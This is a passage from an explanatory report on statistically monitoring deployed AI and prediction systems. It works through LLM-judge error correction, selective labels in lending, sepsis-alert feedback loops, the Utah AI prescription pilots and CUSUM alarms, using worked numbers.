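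When an AI agent acts for the user, for instance by changing an address on file, the judge needs a record of every step. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's final answer can hide endless loops, half-finished tasks or an unsafe step on the way to a correct result. A short script can do some checks without a judge, such as comparing the address on file with the one the applicant sent.

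Judges make mistakes in both directions. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. Suppose that 400 of the chatbot's 10,000 answers are wrong, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Wrong answers | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 320 | 480 | 800 |
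| Judge does not flag | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 8% of the answers, twice the true error rate, and three out of five flags are false. It still classifies 94% of all answers correctly. False flags outnumber correct ones because most answers are acceptable and the judge wrongly flags 5% of those.

The agency can correct the rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. The flagged rate has two parts:

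flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction recovers the rate but doesn't show which 480 of the 800 flags are false.

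To estimate the sensitivity and specificity, the agency needs a *calibration set*, answers that both the experts and the judge have labelled. A small mistake in the specificity can change the estimated error rate a lot. If the specificity were 0.93, the same 8% of flags would mean a true error rate of 1.4%, and if it were 0.97, the rate would be 6.5%. Lee and colleagues also work out how best to divide a fixed number of expert labels. By their rule, the agency should label nearly six acceptable answers for every wrong one, because a mistake about specificity affects the 9,600 acceptable answers, while a mistake about sensitivity affects only the 400 wrong ones.

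An agency that has to pay experts might do better using only their labels, without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected judge beats the same number of expert labels only if the judge is accurate enough, and that its advantage is largest when about half the outputs are wrong. Deployed systems usually have low error rates, which makes it harder for a judge to beat expert labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and none was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was.

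### Combining the judge with the experts

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge to make an expert audit more precise. The experts label a random sample of answers, and the judge labels every answer. Suppose the experts find that 18 of 400 answers are wrong, or 4.5%. The judge flags 34 of the same 400, or 8.5%, but only 8.0% of all answers. The sample was probably a little worse than average by chance, so the basic method lowers the experts' estimate by half a percentage point, to 4.0%.

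In a later version, PPI++, the adjustment has a weight. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it in this form:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be the experts' own. For the chatbot's judge, the best value is about 0.4, which gives 4.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.3%. At a true error rate of 4%, the methods compare like this:

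| Method, each with 400 expert labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±1.9 points |
| Judge, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | ±3.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.4 | ±1.6 points |

Only PPI++ improves on using the expert labels alone here, by about as much as adding 150 expert labels would. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that prediction-powered methods are more precise than the older correction.

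The older correction works better when the error rate changes. Suppose the chatbot's error rate doubles to 8%, so the judge flags 11% of answers, but the agency still relies on expert labels from launch. The older correction gives the correct rate, (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 8%. PPI++ adds 0.4 times the three-percentage-point rise in the flag rate to the old error rate of 4% and gives 5.2%. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods have this bias whenever the error rate in the calibration set differs from the current one. An agency that uses these methods for monitoring therefore has to buy new expert labels every month.

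The older correction can safely use old labels only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' results with the same calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The agency should therefore check the judge again when a supplier updates the chatbot.

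The supplier of the judge may update it too, so a jump in flags could come from either the chatbot or the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. The simplest safeguard is to keep a fixed set of expert-labelled answers and rerun the judge on them after each update. Since the answers stay the same, any change in their flags comes from the judge.

### How well judges agree with experts

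Raw agreement can be high even when a judge catches no bad answers. If 96% of answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 96% of the time. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The chatbot's judge, which is right 94% of the time, has a kappa of only about 0.51.

Much of the recent evidence comes from health care. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends a lot on the choice of expert. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

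Averages also hide large differences between questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for three models, and a majority vote of the three did no better than the best one. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs.

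Experts often don't agree with each other much better than judges agree with them. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, kappa between two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the quality they were rating. Judges reached 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average, which is easier to match than a single expert's ratings because averaging removes some individual quirks. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and models wrote rubrics for ranking AI-written medical notes. The rankings from the models' rubrics matched those of individual clinicians about as well as the clinicians' rankings matched each other, but neither matched closely.

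A model judge may not be as good as another expert, because judges may share the same biases. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that model judges were more lenient than clinicians about how AI answers handled uncertainty. Judges also have trouble noticing what is missing, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which examines AI-written clinical notes. At the benefits agency, such a judge might catch a wrong amount but overlook a missing appeal deadline. Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the same weakness.

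A better rubric seems to help. When two generations of one model family graded how serious the omissions in clinical notes were without a rubric, they reached a kappa of only 0.18. Two models from different families reached 0.66 with a rubric. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that its more structured rubric raised agreement between the judge and medical experts from 0.43 to 0.79, though the developers were testing their own method.

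These studies mostly use collections of outputs that researchers assembled, and much less evidence comes from live systems. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of them evaluate it in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from vendors and other sources outside academic journals. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated monitoring and human checks as an open question.

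### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved treatments that go on the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the company plans to reduce the checks by physicians:

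| Stage | Patients | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample every month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

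ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

Starting with full review is sensible, but 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as almost 3%, and even after 500 patients without one it could be as high as 0.6%. This may be acceptable for an acne cream, which is unlikely to cause serious harm, but it would not be enough for a riskier drug.

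Agreement is also a lenient test. A physician who sees a reasonable prescription may approve it even if they would have chosen another, so a 95% agreement rate doesn't mean that physicians working alone would have prescribed the same thing 95% of the time. The two independent reviews in the first stage can at least show how often physicians disagree with each other.

The third stage combines a sample with cases that are more likely to be bad, so the overall error rate can be estimated only if the two groups are weighted. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month. A physician reviews all 30 cases with side effects or escalations and disagrees with 15. The physician also reviews 97 of the other 970 and disagrees with four. Pooling the reviews without weighting gives 19 disagreements in 127 cases, or 15%. If each of the 97 counts for ten prescriptions, the estimate is 15 + 40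 = 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. This estimate is valid only if the 97 were chosen at random from the 970.

Who reviews the outputs also matters. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla Health's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its own system but allows it to share data with state-vetted outside auditors.

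In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that these results came from Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has begun an independent review.

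### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

In Britain, about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash and colleagues discuss letting AI report normal chest X-rays by itself, so that radiologists can concentrate on the rest. British rules don't allow this yet, because a human has to sign off every report. In the European Union, a system from Oxipit already has regulatory clearance to do it.

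Hospitals often check radiologists by comparing reports on the same image. Nash and colleagues point out that such audits become impossible when radiologists stop reading the images. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal.

Developers can set such a system to miss very few abnormal X-rays. Nash and colleagues cite studies with a sensitivity above 99% for abnormal X-rays, but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 67%, the AI would clear 402 normal X-rays and four abnormal ones, so about 1% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. Radiologists would read the other 594 anyway, which would provide labels for them without extra work.

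Finding errors this rare takes a lot of reading. If radiologists re-read 400 of the "normal" X-rays and found four mistakes, the true share of mistakes could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. To narrow that range, a hospital would have to combine results from several months, or several hospitals would have to pool theirs. The extra reading has other uses. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal images will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and they suggest that trainees could re-read some of the images that the AI clears.

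The auditors would also have to agree on what "normal" means. There is no standard definition, and an image that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. If the developer and the auditors define the word differently, part of the measured error rate will reflect that difference. Labeling the image correctly also may not be enough for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but auditors who looked only at the image would count the report as correct.

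## Decisions that hide or change the outcome they are judged by

Experts can re-read a chest X-ray or reassess a benefit application, whatever the system concluded. But a lender cannot check whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, because it never made the loan. In hospitals, a warning may lead doctors to treat a patient, and the treatment changes the outcome that would have shown whether the warning was right. In both cases, a monitoring team can calculate correctly and still get a misleading error rate.

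### Loans that nobody made

Researchers call labels *selective* when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, find the problem in many fields, from predicting reoffending to diagnosing patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

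Suppose a lender's AI system receives 10,000 applications, approves 7,000 and refuses 3,000. All the numbers below are invented, but a real lender could fill in only the first row:

| | Repays, or would have | Defaults, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System approves | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| System refuses | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Total | 8,450 | 1,550 | 10,000 |

The lender sees 350 defaults among 7,000 loans, or 5%. If refusing someone who would have repaid also counts as an error, the system made 2,150 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 21.5%.

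Now suppose an update makes the system refuse another 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom would have repaid. The true error rate rises to 29.5%, because the system now wrongly refuses 2,700 people. But the lender sees 250 defaults among 6,000 loans, so the default rate falls from 5% to 4.2%, and the lender would probably think the update had improved the system.

Studies of real credit algorithms have found the same kind of distortion. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, evaluations that use only approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair an algorithm is for everyone who applies. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the applicants may also change in response to the model. A lender that replaces its model may therefore change both who applies and whose outcomes it sees.

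### Estimating the missing outcomes

The lender could approve a random 100 of the 3,000 refused applicants. If 60 of them repaid, it would estimate that 60% of all refused applicants would have repaid, with a margin of about 10 percentage points, or between about 1,500 and 2,100 wrong refusals. At a loss of £2,000 each, the 40 defaults would cost the lender £80,000, less any interest the other 60 paid. The lender would also have to wait for the loans to end, and the people who defaulted may be worse off than if it had refused them. A similar test would be much harder to justify for bail, since few people would accept the random release of defendants whom a judge considered dangerous.

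If people make the decisions, the lender may be able to learn from differences in how strict they are. Suppose it assigns applications to loan officers at random. A strict officer approves 600 out of 1,000 applicants, and 24 of them default. A lenient officer approves 800 out of 1,000, and 64 default. Since the two groups of applicants were alike, the lenient officer's extra 200 approvals account for the extra 40 defaults. So about 80% of the applicants whom the lenient officer would approve and the strict officer would refuse repay their loans.

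*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends it from evaluating models to training them. The method causes no extra defaults, but applications must be assigned to officers almost at random, and the calculation above assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. It also gives no information about the 200 people whom even the lenient officer refuses. If one AI system decides every application with the same cut-off, there are no lenient and strict decisions to compare. The lender would have to vary the cut-off at random, which amounts to making random approvals again.

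Lenders can also fill the gap by fitting a model to the borrowers they approved and using it to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of this, and makes clear that the data cannot determine the error rate without further assumptions. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when every relevant fact is on record. For example, a lender that has refused everyone with an income below £15,000 has no borrowers in that income range to learn from.

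De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* also relies on experts, to predict whether patients with neurological damage will recover. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered, so experts give their best guess. Such guesses are better than ignoring these patients, but if every expert were too pessimistic, they would confirm each other's mistakes.

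A lender can avoid relying on any assumption by calculating *bounds*, the lowest and highest error rates that fit its data. The system made 350 errors if none of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid, and 3,350 if all of them would have, so its error rate is between 3.5% and 33.5%. After the update, the range is 2.5% to 42.5%. Bounds cost the lender nothing and always contain the true error rate, but these are far too wide to show whether the update helped. They do at least show that the fall in defaults isn't proof that it did.

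### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns doctors about patients at risk. Suppose such a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, 200 of the flagged patients would develop sepsis without extra treatment, and treatment would prevent half of these cases.

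| | Doctors ignore the warnings | Doctors treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 50 of 9,000 | 50 of 9,000 |
| Share of warnings that seem correct | 20% | 10% |
| Share of sepsis cases that were flagged | 80% | 67% |

The system makes the same predictions in both columns. In the second column, its warnings spare 100 people from sepsis, and each counts as a false alarm. If doctors later began to ignore the warnings, the system's performance figures would recover while more patients developed sepsis. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a particularly difficult problem, because a model's predictions assume that nobody has acted on them.

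The effect depends on how well the treatment works and how often doctors follow the warnings. A hospital that knew both could correct for the effect, but hospitals usually have to estimate them from records that the warnings have already influenced.

### Evaluations of Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which also made the COVID tool that hospitals adopted early in the pandemic, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model raised alerts in 18% of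 stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers disagreed with Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, and with its view of when sepsis begins, but they didn't think Epic had miscalculated.

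Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model warned doctors before they already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same university and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 85% of sepsis cases, this sign came before the patient met the formal definition. The model's apparent accuracy depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

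| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all patients in the study developed sepsis, so a flag from the model before treatment gave practically no information. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model did badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. With that input, it could warn doctors about patients because the doctors were already worried about them. Here the doctors' actions made the model look better than it was, which is the reverse of the problem in the invented example.

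Some of the decline occurs simply because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests that it relied more on doctors, but doesn't show exactly how much of the loss was due to that.

These results are for the first version. Epic released a second in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The second version clearly does better on the test the first one failed. By August 2025,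 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original.

It still raises many false alarms. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Measured performance also still depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately.

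The hospitals in the four-system study were already acting on the new model's alerts, which may have affected the labels. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if they had organ dysfunction and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, that patient may be recorded as a sepsis case, and the false alarm then counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, but the old model had also been raising alerts, so the earlier rate could have been affected in the same way. The team would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

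### Monitoring a model that doctors act on

If a hospital looks only at patients who did not get extra treatment, their outcomes were not altered by it, but the group's ordinary error rate could still rise or fall while the model stays equally good. These are mostly patients with low scores, and the mix of patients will change as doctors come to trust the system more or less.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose comparing patients with the same score. Among untreated patients whom the model gives a 30% risk, about 30% should have the bad outcome. If the share rises to 45%, the predictions have become too low for these patients, whether doctors treated most patients with that score or only a few. The method adds up these differences over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit.

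Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that this works if either of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to any further differences in risk. If doctors also use other information, the method can take it into account as long as somebody records it.
- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose they treat the patients who look sickest, so that only 22% of the untreated patients with a 30% score have the bad outcome. If that figure later rises to 32%, the risk has still risen by ten points.

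The second condition is useful because doctors nearly always know something that is not in the records. But it can fail if doctors begin to suspect that the model has deteriorated, because they may then rely more on their own judgement. That changes the bias just when the monitoring team needs it to stay constant. In a simulation of the worst case, where both changes happened at once, the method became 30% less likely to detect the deterioration.

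Too much trust in a model can also delay an alarm. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risk rose mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the model, because few high-risk patients remained untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention that hospitals could withhold the model's recommendations for some patients at random where this is ethical, but for sepsis that would mean withholding warnings that might save lives.

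They also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The alarm was plausible, because the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, but the method could not show which of these was the cause.

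A later paper covers more of the choices that a hospital faces. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment. The paper compares three standards that the hospital could monitor:

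| Standard | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On average, enough predictions are correct | Easy to understand | Can hide a decline in one group |
| Enough predictions are correct in each chosen group | Detects a decline in those groups | Needs more data before launch and may miss other groups |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Most sensitive | An alarm is harder to interpret and may concern a very small group |

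For each standard, the hospital can use records in which doctors chose the treatment, or it can assign follow-up appointments at random with known probabilities. Random assignment lets it use those probabilities to weight the results, so a patient who had a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment they received counts as four patients. Without random assignment, the hospital must estimate the probabilities for the first two standards, and the estimates become unreliable if doctors treat almost every patient who has a high score.

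In simulations, a simple calculation that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes one of the slowest. Among the methods that took treatment into account, the third standard was consistently the most likely to detect it. Randomly assigning treatment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes under the less common treatment, but slowed it down otherwise. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that, for this model, the third standard with ordinary records is a reasonable choice. Hospitals would then not need to experiment on their patients. But this approach again assumes that doctors' choices depend only on recorded facts, which hospitals cannot confirm from their records.

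*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) also uses causal inference to account for the effects of treatment. The need for such methods weakens the idea that measuring errors is a simple alternative to understanding a system. A hospital still needs a good account of what doctors do with a model's score, though it may not need to know how the model calculates it.

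### Predicting cost instead of illness

An outcome can be recorded for every patient, and unaffected by the prediction, and still be the wrong one to judge a model by. The usual definition of sepsis may be an example. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition. A warning two hours before the patient met the definition would count as a success, although it would come five hours after the average time the clinicians chose.

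*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a more serious case, in which US health systems used an algorithm to select patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. That must have seemed reasonable, since sick people usually cost more and every bill is on record. However, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

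Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition adds $2,500 a year to the cost of a White patient's care and $2,000 to that of a Black patient. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, and the algorithm predicts costs perfectly:

| | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Offered |
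| Black patient | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | Not offered |
| Black patient | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Offered |

A health system that monitored this algorithm against cost would go through the following steps without finding a problem:

1. It compares predicted with actual costs in a random sample and finds no errors.
2. It repeats the comparison every month and finds no change from the reference period, because the difference in spending existed before launch.
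3. It calculates the error separately for Black and White patients and finds none in either group.
4. It compares Black and White patients with the same score and finds that their care costs the same.

A larger sample or a more sensitive alarm would not help, because as a prediction of cost the algorithm is right.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by looking at a different outcome, patients' health. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. In the invented example, a score of $10,000 corresponds to four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. The comparison required scores, health records and patients' race, but no explanation of why any patient received a particular score.

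This is good evidence that measuring a population can reveal a serious injustice, but it did so here only because the researchers questioned the target. London's advice to name the tasks a system is accurate for would have helped, because predicting spending and choosing who needs care are different tasks.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had less access to care, a comparison based on diagnoses may have understated how much sicker they were.

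## Deciding when a change in the error rate is real

Suppose the experts at the invented benefits agency audit 400 cases each month and find 20 errors in March and 27 in April. The measured error rate has risen from 5% to 6.75%. But if the true rate were still 5%, about one month in fourteen would have 27 or more errors, so the rise may be due to chance.

A model's measured performance can vary a lot even when the link between its scores and the outcomes stays the same. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied a model that predicts which US homeowners will pay off their mortgage early. Its AUC rose and fell from month to month between 2004 and 2015. Xu simulated the same months with the real loans and the real number of early repayments, but kept the link between scores and repayment fixed and let chance decide which borrowers paid early. The simulations reproduced 78% of the variance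 in the real AUC, though the uncertainty is wide (57% to 100%). A manager who investigated every dip would mostly have been investigating noise.

### A test with a margin

Dolin and colleagues want formal hypothesis tests to replace informal judgements about such changes. A test starts from the assumption that the system has not become meaningfully worse, and raises an alarm only if the data would be improbable under that assumption. In terms of error rates, the assumption is:

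current error rate − error rate in the reference period ≤ margin

They also describe a test that uses no reference period. It assumes that the current error rate is no higher than a fixed maximum, such as a regulator's limit.

Suppose the agency's reference rate is 5% and it allows a margin of two percentage points. It then needs good evidence that the rate is above 7%. If the true rate were exactly 7%, a sample of 400 would contain 38 or more errors less than 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 38 errors. Without the margin, it would raise an alarm at 28.

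The margin prevents alarms about trivial changes but makes serious ones easier to miss. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the agency would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least 38 errors in any one month. If it rose to 8%, the chance would be about one in six.

Dolin and colleagues say the margin should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful drop in performance. At the agency, a margin of two points means accepting up to 200 more wrong decisions a month. Statistical methods can't determine whether that is tolerable, so somebody has to decide. A supplier has an interest in a wide margin, so the agency should probably set it, before anyone has seen the results. Xu registered the tolerance for the mortgage study before downloading the loan records.

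### The problem of looking every week

A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the agency uses it on a system that is exactly at the limit. If the agency tests a fresh sample every week for a year, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Testing all the data since launch each week, instead of only the new cases, doesn't prevent excess false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stable stream of up to 1,000 cases and applied an ordinary 10% test. When they tested once, the false alarm rate was about the intended 10%. When they tested repeatedly as data arrived, the rate soon rose well above that. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary test is valid only if the analyst fixes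 the sample size in advance.

The agency could require stronger evidence in each monthly test. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a year of 12 tests, each test can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.4%. Without a margin, this raises the alarm level from 28 errors to 33. If the true error rate were 7.5%, the chance of an alarm in a given month would fall from about two-thirds to less than a third. Each test also uses only that month's data, so the evidence from five slightly bad months in a row is never combined.

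### The CUSUM chart

A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from case to case. Engineers have used such charts in quality control since the 1950s. To build one, the agency chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and a rate it wants to detect quickly, say 10%. It then keeps a score:

- Each error adds ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.69, because errors are twice as likely at the higher rate.
- Each correct decision subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ −0.054.
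- If the score would fall below zero, the agency sets it to zero.

At an error rate of 5%, the score loses 0.017 per case on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 10%, it gains 0.0207 per case. With an alarm threshold of 5, detection therefore takes roughly 5 / 0.0207 ≈ 240 cases after the change, or about two and a half weeks at 400 audited cases a month. (The floor at zero makes the true average a little shorter.)

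The floor prevents a long period of good performance from offsetting later errors. Without it, a system that had performed well for two years could then perform badly for many months before the score recovered.

On a stable system, the score will still reach the threshold by chance sooner or later. A higher threshold makes this rarer but delays real alarms:

| Threshold | Cases needed to detect a rise to 10% | Average time to a false alarm at 5% |
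|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 (11 days) | 1,300 cases (3 months) |
| 5 | 240 (18 days) | 11,000 cases (over 2 years) |
| 7 | 340 (25 days) | 84,000 cases (over 17 years) |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 delays detection by a week but makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. This trade-off is less favourable for small changes. At an error rate of 7%, the chart's score still drifts slightly downwards, so it reaches even a threshold of 5 only through a chance cluster of errors, after around 900 cases on average. An agency that cares about a rise to 7% should design the chart for that rate and accept a longer wait.

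The chart also requires a reasonable expected rate for the cases, which covariate shift can change, for example when a recession brings more complicated applications. A *risk-adjusted* CUSUM allows for this by giving each case its own expected rate. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used such charts for two commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays. They had no labels, so they charted how often each system reported a finding, such as a mass, and adjusted for the patient's age and sex. To set each threshold, they simulated 5,000 histories of a stable system and chose the level that about 5% of them crossed.

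### Betting against the error rate

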